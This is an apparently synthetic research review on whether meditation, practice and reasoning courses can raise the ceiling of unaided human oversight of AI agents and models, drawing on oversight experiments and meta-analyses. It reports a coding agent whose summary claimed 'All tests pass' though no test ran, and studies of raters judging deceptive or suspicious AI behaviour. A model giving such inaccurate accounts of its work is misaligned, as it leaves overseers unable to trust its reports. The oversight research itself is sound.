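# Can training make people better overseers of AI? Meditation, practice and reasoning methods, and the limits of unaided human oversight

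## What would it mean for unaided human oversight to have a ceiling?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people, called overseers, check what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by the same two duties, monitoring and intervening. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and software companies depend on it whenever a programmer reads AI-written code before releasing it.

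Overseers get tired, misjudge things and run out of time. Psychologists have tested many ways of improving people's attention or judgement, including meditation, computerised brain training, practice with feedback, courses on bias and structured methods of reasoning. If such training works well, better-trained overseers could help supervise more capable AI. If it does little, people may already be close to the *ceiling* of human checking (the highest accuracy and volume of checking they could reach through training alone), and safety would have to come mostly from other measures. These conclusions depend a good deal on what the ceiling limits and how much we can learn about it from training studies.

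### Reading the record of a coding agent

One example of human oversight is supervising a coding agent, an AI system that receives a programming request, then reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself until it returns a result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a command), or roughly 110 per session.

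A session can leave three records: the plan the agent wrote, the log of its actions, and the summary it wrote at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these records across 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of the same collection. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary had four claims. Summaries referred to about one action in eleven. One summary included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had never run a test, and its log held only file reads and text searches through the test files. An overseer who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt that claim. To catch the error, they would have to read the log and notice that it contains no test run.

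Sometimes the log is in order and the fault is in the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent, and planted defects in some of the agent's code. In a billing task the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, yet it passed the automatic checks that came with the task. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with an approved charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should come to zero and doesn't. So the overseer has to think of what might be wrong, build a test that would expose it, read the result correctly and then get the code repaired. (Careful reading of the code can also do it.)

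Most of this oversight happens after the agent has finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the task with it and reviewed the code afterwards, but rarely watched it work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should also supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors and some wrong actions are hard or impossible to undo.

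Oversight is *unaided* when the person judges without help from another AI system. A developer who reads the log and writes a refund test by hand is working unaided, even if they use a text editor and a test program, but one who asks a second AI model to review the first one's code is not. One case is less clear. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could ask the agent to check its own work, and some did. Those participants had no help from another system, but their judgement wasn't quite independent either.

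*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them, usually with AI help. Two definitions of the term are in use. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares this with a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, in which the problem is to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight. The older definition concerns a shortage of human attention and the newer one a shortage of human ability, and training might relieve one without affecting the other.

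### Accuracy, volume and difficulty

"Ceiling" can refer to at least three limits.

*Accuracy* is how often a person correctly judges cases they can understand. The billing function is such a case. Everyone in the experiment had shown basic knowledge of Python in a practice task, yet across 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, participants fixed the defect in 28. In 35 attempts, their own tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant. Training in attention or reasoning aims mostly to reduce errors like these.

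*Volume* is the number of cases a person can check. *Failure as a Process* (2026) set out to label where each failure began and what caused it in 1,794 records of agents' work, which contained more than 63,000 steps. The paper describes doing this by hand alone as prohibitively expensive. Instead, an AI model drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each complete record and decided the final labels. The obstacle was the number of steps, not the difficulty of any single step for an expert.

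Overseers also face a trade-off between accuracy and volume. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An eight-hour day fits about 44 tasks at the slower pace and 83 at the faster one. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so careful checking itself adds less than the full five minutes, though it is unlikely to add nothing. A course that makes people more careful could therefore raise their accuracy and lower their volume, and a study that gave everyone the same number of questions without timing them would record only the gain in accuracy.

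*Difficulty* limits oversight when a person cannot understand a case, however long they look at it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes tasks that exceed the ability of any single expert and proposes a way to use weaker judgements about them. Paying closer attention doesn't help an overseer with such a case. They would need an education in the relevant field, which takes years and may not exist for work that spans several fields.

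*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces failures of supervision to two conditions that correspond to volume and difficulty: the agent acts faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Which limit overseers will reach first is a matter of judgement, but Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm them long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. Their evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where code output has grown and the number of human review comments per line has fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and write nothing. If Bodkin and colleagues are right, most training research addresses the less urgent limit, difficulty, because it measures accuracy far more often than throughput.

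### How training studies measure a gain

A typical training study divides volunteers at random into two groups, trains one of them, tests both and compares the averages. Since each study uses its own test, researchers express the difference as an *effect size*, written d or g:

effect size = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ spread between individuals

The spread is the standard deviation, and g is d with a slight correction for small samples. An effect size of 0 means training made no difference to the average score. With an effect size of 1.0, the average trained person would score higher than about 84% of untrained people, if scores follow a bell curve.

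An untrained group that gets nothing, or something nobody would mistake for training, is a *passive control*. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* counts as passive both volunteers who only sit the tests and volunteers who watch educational DVDs. An *active control* group gets a different activity that takes similar effort and is similarly appealing. The choice of control matters a lot because people who believe they have received brain training may try harder on the second test, and that effort looks just like a gain in ability. In 2013 Boot and colleagues suggested that differences in expectation between groups could account for some or all of the published successes of brain training.

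Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, suggest how large the problem can be. They pooled studies of memory exercises, video games, music lessons and similar activities to measure effects on abilities the activities had not directly exercised. The average effect was 0.12 across all the studies as published, but 0.00 when they kept only comparisons with active controls and corrected for publication bias. Because they made both adjustments at once, the drop can't be attributed to expectation alone.

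A gain in those unexercised abilities would be *far transfer*, which is improvement on tasks unlike the trained one. *Near transfer* is improvement on similar tasks. In Gobet and Sala's example, a person practises a memory game that involves comparing each item with the one two places back. Doing better when the item is three places back is near transfer, and doing better on an IQ test is far transfer. They found that near transfer does occur. A course on finding faults in agents' code would need only near transfer to help an overseer, but a meditation course would need far transfer.

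A measure of how well someone finds faults must also count false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every fault and is useless. Signal detection theory, first developed to study the limits of the senses, therefore measures two things separately. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before raising an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. In the terms used in *Beyond detection rate*, a faulty case ends in a hit or a miss, and a sound case ends in a false alarm or a correct rejection.

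The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), for which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A person who cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero. A case is beyond the difficulty limit when d′ is zero for everybody.

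### What an effect of 0.26 would buy

Debiasing training, which aims to reduce systematic errors of judgement, had an average effect of 0.26 in a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). That moves the average person to about the 60th percentile of untrained people. Estimating what this might mean for catching faults requires assuming some numbers.

Suppose overseers have an average d′ of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between individuals, and keep false alarms at 5%. Then z(hit rate) = 1.0 − 1.645 = −0.645, which gives a detection rate of 26%. An effect of 0.26 standard deviations raises d′ by 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13. Then z(hit rate) = 1.13 − 1.645 = −0.515, and the detection rate rises to 30%.

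| Overseer | d′ | False alarms | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, untrained | 1.00 | 5% | 26% |
| Average, after a gain of 0.26 | 1.13 | 5% | 30% |
| Untrained, but quicker to raise an alarm | 1.00 | 6.5% | 30% |

Out of a hundred faults, the trained overseer catches four more but still misses seventy. The last row shows an overseer who has learned only to be a little more suspicious. This overseer catches as many faults as the trained one but raises more false alarms. If a study reports only how many faults people caught, readers cannot distinguish between these two overseers.

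The spread of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. The trained overseer detects 28% of faults with a spread of 0.25 and 35% with a spread of 1.0. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that a gain measured in tests of bias carries over in full to fault-finding.

### From small gains to a ceiling

The argument from training studies to a ceiling is roughly as follows. Researchers have tried many methods of improving people's thinking and attention. The average gains are small, and they shrink when studies use better controls. A small gain in sensitivity produces a small gain in detection. Training therefore cannot raise unaided oversight far above its present level, and reliably supervising much more capable systems will require something other than better-trained people.

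The argument is sound enough up to the small gain in detection. But its conclusion is about the most that people could achieve, and the evidence comes from how the average volunteer did on a test, usually after a short course. That leaves three gaps between the evidence and the conclusion.

The average gain from training can hide much larger gains by a few people. A mean gain of 0.26 could equally mean that everybody improves by that amount or that nine people in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 2.6. In the worked example, that tenth person, starting from average, would go from detecting 26% of faults to detecting 74%, and an organisation that could find such people would have a much higher ceiling than the mean suggests. A large enough study could check for this, because the spread of the trained group would widen by about a quarter. Averages can also hide enormous differences between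 people who have had no training. Bowman and colleagues gave two sets of hard questions to five people each. Without AI help, one person scored 84% on the exam questions against 57% for the other four, and one scored 89% on the timed reading questions against 49%. The researchers left both out of their results because the experiment needed people who lacked the relevant skills. Five people per task is far too few to estimate how common such performers are, and answering exam questions isn't oversight.

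Most courses are also short. A trial that ends after a few weeks measures the gain at that point, but finding a ceiling would require training people until they stopped improving. Quick gains are at least possible on tasks that resemble oversight. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Every participant received this feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from it and how much from getting used to the tasks. Both rounds also took place in a single session, so we don't know whether any of the gain would have lasted a month.

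Laboratory tasks also differ from the job. In that experiment, four of every six tasks contained a planted fault, and each task was a single function with a correct answer. An overseer at work may check hundreds of sound cases before reaching a faulty one, and may never learn about the faults they missed. These differences would suggest that laboratory results overstate how well people do at work. But one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and the same person might well check harder when a mistake would cost money. It is therefore unclear whether laboratory results overstate or understate performance at work, and the answer could differ between workplaces.

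People with years of training, such as professional programmers or long-term meditators, may perform better partly because they were selected, by themselves or by an employer. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Learning to program may have made the advanced group better at catching an agent's mistakes, or people who are good at spotting mistakes may be more likely to enjoy programming and stay with it. The percentages are also uncertain, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Random assignment would separate the effect of training from that of selection, but it is feasible for an eight-week course and not for ten years in a profession. The training most likely to bring a person near the ceiling is therefore the hardest to distinguish from talent.

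## How accurately do people oversee AI systems now?

Any training for overseers has to improve on what people manage without it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They put 3,957 questions from eight datasets to 416 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some questions asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge. The raters received instructions for each task but no special training. Three people answered each question without AI help, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of help, for 35,613 judgements in all. Each group of three was treated as a committee, and its most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

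Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more accurate of the two AI models in the main comparison, was right on 65.3%.

That near-tie partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they required a screening model to score below 70%. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. Sonnet 4.6 was also no longer a leading model when the study appeared. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a more ordinary sample of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

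Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. These are some of the results from Shi and colleagues' test questions:

| Task | One rater | Committee of three | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robot refuse? | 83% | 85% | 78% |
| Factual questions | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| Cultural knowledge | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| Is the agent behaving suspiciously? | 56% | 61% | 69% |
| Is the chatbot's message deceptive? | 46% | 47% | 47% |

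Neither people nor Sonnet did better than chance on deception. Voting didn't help, because a majority vote of three people who are guessing is no more accurate than one person's guess. The robot result looks much more encouraging, but the unaided answers came from only 11 people.

### How often people correct a model's mistakes

Overall accuracy matters less to an overseer than accuracy on the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues therefore define two measures. *Opportunity* is the share of all questions on which people are right and the model is wrong. *Risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right, so that following them would do harm. For unaided committees and Sonnet, the results divide up like this:

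| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, which is 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would be right on 78.0% of the questions, but in practice nobody knows that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always using the better of the two sources.

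People and models also tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347), but both were wrong on 22%. However, Sonnet's results correlated less with the committees' (0.41) than with those of Gemini 3 Flash (0.60).

Some of the corrections come from a different criterion, meaning a different readiness to raise an alarm. On one group of robot tasks, people were more cautious than Sonnet, and this made them right more often. They refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted two that Sonnet refused. They also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted one that Sonnet refused. On reports by a simulated share trader, people were more lenient. They cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught.

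### What happened when the model helped

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no preferred answer marked. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed with help, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini on questions the model could answer. But on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. Help made people's answers more like the model's, even where the model was wrong, a pattern psychologists call automation bias.

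In one case, a chatbot told a user that their demographic group was "statistically less likely" to have eating disorders, which assumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions did not, even though the correct reading was on their list. Across the deception questions where Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

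These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters at random, so the raters who had help may have differed from the others. But a weaker group would presumably have done worse on all the questions, while these raters did better on those the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. The help probably caused at least part of the drop.

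### What people check in an agent's work

Someone checking an agent's work, unlike someone judging a single answer, must first decide what to look at, and many of the failures begin there. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 attempts, although they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic tests in 65 of the 71. The 43 misses break down as follows.

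| Where the checking stopped | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory automatic tests | 6 |
| A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A specific check of something unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person did not understand | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the person never produced any evidence of the defect. The hardest defect was in a function that merges overlapping gym classes in the same room. It also merged back-to-back classes, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only one person in 12 fixed it. A test with one class ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten would have exposed it.

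*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common reason, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer.

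Another participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using different summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. When participants saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, they identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. When they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%. The tasks differed between the two formats, which may account for some of the gap.

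The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface built around that list. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the log and 77.1% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both cases, and that accuracy was higher with the new interface only because they wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the log. The new interface did reduce the time people took to find an error, from 271 seconds to about 230.

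### Sensitivity in three checking tasks

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that an AI model had written. Assertions are lines of code that specify what must be true of a function's result, and about half of these were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones.

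In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the verdicts of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and disputed 10% of the correct verdicts. Experts who spotted an error often did not revise their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

These figures give a rough d′, a measure of how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones. The last column shows an estimate of how many faults each group would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases.

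| Study | Faults caught | False alarms | d′ | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 15% |
| *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 30% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary log | 54% | 8% | 1.5 | 44% |

The d′ of 1.0 assumed in the earlier example is within this range. The estimates pool different people and cases, and the last row is based on only 48 judgements. Errors were also much more frequent than in most jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks like these, so the table is better evidence of how well people spot a fault when looking for one than of what happens on an ordinary working day.

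### Confidence is a poor guide

Overseers mostly don't know when they are likely to be wrong, which makes it hard for them to pass those cases to somebody else. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the defect. Learning their results after the first three tasks didn't measurably improve how well their confidence matched their success. The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues had an average confidence of about 4 on a scale up to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

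People were less confident with Magentic-UI's ordinary log than with the new interface, but no better calibrated. With the log, their confidence averaged 3.5 out of 7 when they caught a wrong answer and 3.6 when they missed one. The new interface raised these averages to 4.2 and 4.8. It therefore raised confidence more when people missed the wrong answer, although the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

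Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Sixteen participants in the coding experiment caught one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally claimed to be thorough did not check more than others.

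### Do experts oversee better than novices?

The evidence conflicts on whether more skilled programmers oversee AI better. In the coding experiment, programmers with more skill fixed more of the hidden defects, although experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants, found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

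The difference between the two tasks may explain this. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a success only when the person also repaired the code, which programming skill helps with, while Kaufman and colleagues asked only for a verdict. But each of Kaufman's participants judged at most ten assertions, so individual scores were noisy and the study could have missed a moderate effect of skill. Neither study compared people who oversee AI for a living with people who are new to it, the comparison a training programme would most need.

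Scientific peer review is a rough parallel to overseeing AI, since reviewers are experts who check work they did not produce, and they evidently miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research, describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training packages improved this only modestly.

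### Which failures look trainable

The best candidate for training is the ability to recognise what evidence would expose a defect. Not knowing this accounts for most of the misses in the coding experiment, and software testers already learn habits that help, such as trying values that fall exactly on a boundary. Participants also seemed to get better at choosing checks with practice. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (92% of attempts in the first and 91% in the second), but the share in which they recognised the defect through a relevant check rose from 31% to 54%. Jain and colleagues also report that their fact-checkers improved with practice.

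In follow-up interviews by Kaufman and colleagues, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that disproved it (18 of 29 cases), but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. This suggests that a course could teach people to look for such examples before they become suspicious, which might help them catch errors that seem fine at first reading.

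Some overseers also misunderstand the job. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts who were supposed to oversee an AI that marks students' tests began by marking all the tests themselves. Later they proposed concentrating on the cases where the AI was most likely to be wrong. Instruction could probably lead people to this approach sooner.

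Other failures look harder to fix with training. One participant noticed that Magentic-UI was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. That person knew enough to object but chose not to make the effort, which has more to do with stakes and incentives than with skill. People may also check carefully for only a short time after seeing a failure. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

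Sometimes the record lacks information the overseer needs. A participant who wanted to know whether Magentic-UI had searched thoroughly could check the facts it had found, but not the sources it had never opened. In some fields, even experts disagree about what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked for major errors in 40 data analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Practice with feedback requires someone who can identify the right answer, and it isn't clear who could do that for work like this.

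## How much do meditation courses improve thinking and work?

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a hidden defect never ran a check that could have exposed it. Meditation could help overseers only by improving the attention and self-control that careful checking needs, because it doesn't teach them which checks to run.

The most established course is mindfulness-based stress reduction, or MBSR. Lenze, Voegtle and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Mindfulness Training and Exercise on Cognitive Function in Older Adults*, followed its standard format of eight weekly classes of two and a half hours, a half-day retreat and daily practice at home. The basic exercise is to hold attention on an object, usually the feeling of breathing. When people notice that their mind has wandered, they drop the distracting thought and return to the breath, and they repeat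 this for the whole session. Courses also teach open monitoring, a looser form in which people observe whatever thoughts and sensations arise without concentrating on any of them. Most add slow, attentive movement and the "body scan", in which people move their attention through the body part by part.

*Meditation in the Workplace* (Williams and Polito, 2022) describes two ways meditation could improve judgement. People often judge by quick associations because careful reasoning takes effort. Someone who has practised returning their attention to the present might take in more of what is in front of them and assume less. Practice might also strengthen sustained attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), which would make careful reasoning easier. Either benefit would be far transfer, in which practising one skill improves performance on a very different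 task. For example, an overseer reading an agent's log might notice that a promised test run is missing, or still remember the task's requirements after a hundred entries.

### Gains on cognitive tests

*The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 randomised trials of in-person group courses, with 2,238 participants. It included only test scores, not people's ratings of their own thinking. The table gives the main results with 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

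| Trials or outcome | Number of trials | Effect size (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials and tests | 45 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Passive control | 28 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| Active control | 22 | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Working memory | 13 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Staying alert | 22 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.24 |
| Suppressing automatic responses | 17 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Average age under 60 | 30 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
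| Average age 60 or over | 15 | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |

Against active controls, such as classes on health or relaxation, the gain was small enough that it could easily be zero. Whitfield and colleagues therefore caution that the benefits may come from things any decent course provides, such as company, a supportive teacher and the expectation of improving. (When they tested directly whether the type of control changed the effect, the difference was not statistically significant, so this remains a plausible reading and no more.)

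The working memory result is the most promising for overseers. But staying alert probably matters as much in a long review, and the gain in alertness was only 0.08. None of the trials reported a test of reasoning, so this meta-analysis doesn't directly show whether people judge better after a course.

Zainal and Newman (2023) found larger effects in *Mindfulness enhances cognitive functioning*, which pooled 111 trials with 9,538 people new to meditation. Seven outcomes improved, including sustained attention, accuracy on working-memory tests and people's ratings of their own thinking. Effects on those seven ranged from 0.26 to 0.64 against a waiting list or no treatment, and from 0.19 to 0.39 against active controls.

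Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Zainal and Newman accepted self-ratings, which people can easily inflate when they hope a course has worked. Their ranges also cover only the outcomes that improved, which leaves out processing speed, verbal fluency and memory for events. The 0.15 from Whitfield and colleagues averages outcomes that improved with outcomes that didn't. However, Whitfield and colleagues may have missed some gains. For tests that record both speed and accuracy, they used only summary scores, such as the difference between easy and hard trials. Zainal and Newman found gains in accuracy but not in speed, and summary scores could have hidden some of the accuracy gains.

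The two teams disagree about which participants benefit more. Zainal and Newman found stronger effects in people with elevated psychiatric symptoms than in healthy people, whereas Whitfield and colleagues found an effect of 0.09 in people with a diagnosis and 0.18 in people without one. Zainal and Newman also found stronger effects in trials that analysed only the people who finished, which tends to make a course look more effective than it is if the people it didn't help drop out.

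Neither team's figure is clearly right, but even with the higher estimates, the average overseer in the earlier worked example would still miss most faults. That overseer catches 26% of faults. An effect of 0.07 would raise this to 27%, and an effect of 0.39 to 33%.

### A trial with 585 older adults

A single large trial avoids some of the problems of pooling small ones. Lenze and colleagues recruited 585 people aged 65 to 84 who had noticed trouble with their memory or concentration but did not have dementia. Participants were randomly assigned to mindfulness-based stress reduction (MBSR), exercise, both, or classes on managing their health. The health classes took the same amount of time as the mindfulness classes and were also held in groups, and the staff who ran the tests did not know who had taken which course. After the first eight weeks, the mindfulness classes met monthly until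 month 18, with a target of an hour of meditation a day at home.

Average scores rose whether or not people took the mindfulness course. After six months, those who had taken it averaged 0.44 on memory tests, and those who had not averaged 0.48, on a scale with a starting average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On tests of executive function (skills such as switching between tasks and resisting distraction), the averages were 0.39 with the course and 0.31 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences at 18 months. Lenze and colleagues think the general rise probably came from expectation or from taking the tests repeatedly. Without a comparison group, the 0.44 rise in memory scores would have looked like an effect of the course.

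This is a fairly informative null result. The interval for executive function runs from −0.02 to 0.19, so a small benefit remains possible, but the active-control effects that Zainal and Newman report are about 0.19 or larger. Poor attendance doesn't explain the result, because the median participant went to 90% of the mindfulness classes in the first six months, and excluding people who practised or attended less made no difference. Scepticism among the meditators doesn't explain it either, because they found their course slightly more credible than the control group found theirs.

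It is unclear why the course did not raise people's scores on a questionnaire about how mindful they were. It may have failed to teach mindfulness, although experts who reviewed recordings of the classes rated the teaching competent. Lenze and colleagues suggest that mindfulness training may have no clearly measurable effect. In an interview published by WashU Medicine in *Exercise, mindfulness don't appear to boost cognitive function in older adults*, Lenze also warned against concluding from the trial that these practices help nobody.

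Two smaller trials in older adults follow a similar pattern. According to *Mindfulness Training for Healthy Aging* (2017), one found that MBSR improved executive function compared with a waiting list, but the gain had disappeared three weeks after the course. The other compared MBSR with reading and relaxation and found no difference.

Most overseers of AI are presumably younger than these participants, but that is not an obvious reason to expect a larger benefit. Whitfield and colleagues found that the average effect across the trials they pooled was, if anything, larger in older people. They suggest that it may be easier to restore an ability that has declined than to push a healthy adult beyond their peak. If so, meditation would help least the healthy adults at their peak, who matter most for how good unaided oversight can get.

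### Performance at work

Someone could become better at their job without scoring higher on a memory test, for example by wasting less time or coping better with interruptions. *Mindfulness-Based Programmes for Work Performance* (Vainre, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 randomised trials with 16,054 participants, mostly employees and students. Its main outcome was task performance, meaning the quantity and quality of a person's assigned work.

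In the month after a course, participants performed better on tasks than passive control groups by 0.25 (22 trials, interval 0.06 to 0.44). Only four trials used an active control designed to improve performance in some other way. The average difference in those trials was 0.12 (interval −0.30 to 0.55), which is too uncertain to show whether meditation works better than the alternatives.

There are good reasons to doubt even the 0.25 estimate. All the trials behind it had a high risk of bias. The reviewers also found 41 potentially eligible trials with no available results more than three years after registration. In 61 of the 99 trials, the researchers had developed or taught the course themselves. Vainre and colleagues rate their overall confidence in the evidence as very low.

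Most of the 22 trials asked people to rate their own performance, but self-flattery doesn't seem to explain the gain. The effect was at least as large in trials that used other measures, such as grades (0.31, against 0.25 for self-ratings). The gain seems to fade. Between five and 24 weeks after the course, the effect on task performance was 0.03 across 13 trials. Vainre and colleagues write that effects may last for several months, but their evidence for this comes from other outcomes, such as engagement, cooperation and adapting to change.

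The effects also varied widely around the average. The effect was 0.43 for students and 0.16 for employees, although this difference could be due to chance. Vainre and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere between −0.51 and 1.01, so an employer could see a large improvement, no change or a decline.

It is also unclear what a gain in general performance would mean for oversight. Careful checking takes longer, so a measure that combines quality and quantity of work might show no change even if overseers caught more faults.

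### Meditation and biased decisions

A few experiments have tested judgement directly, usually with a single short meditation session. The best-known ones study the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already put money or effort into it. A developer may be making this mistake if they keep patching an agent's hopeless solution because the agent has already spent hours on it.

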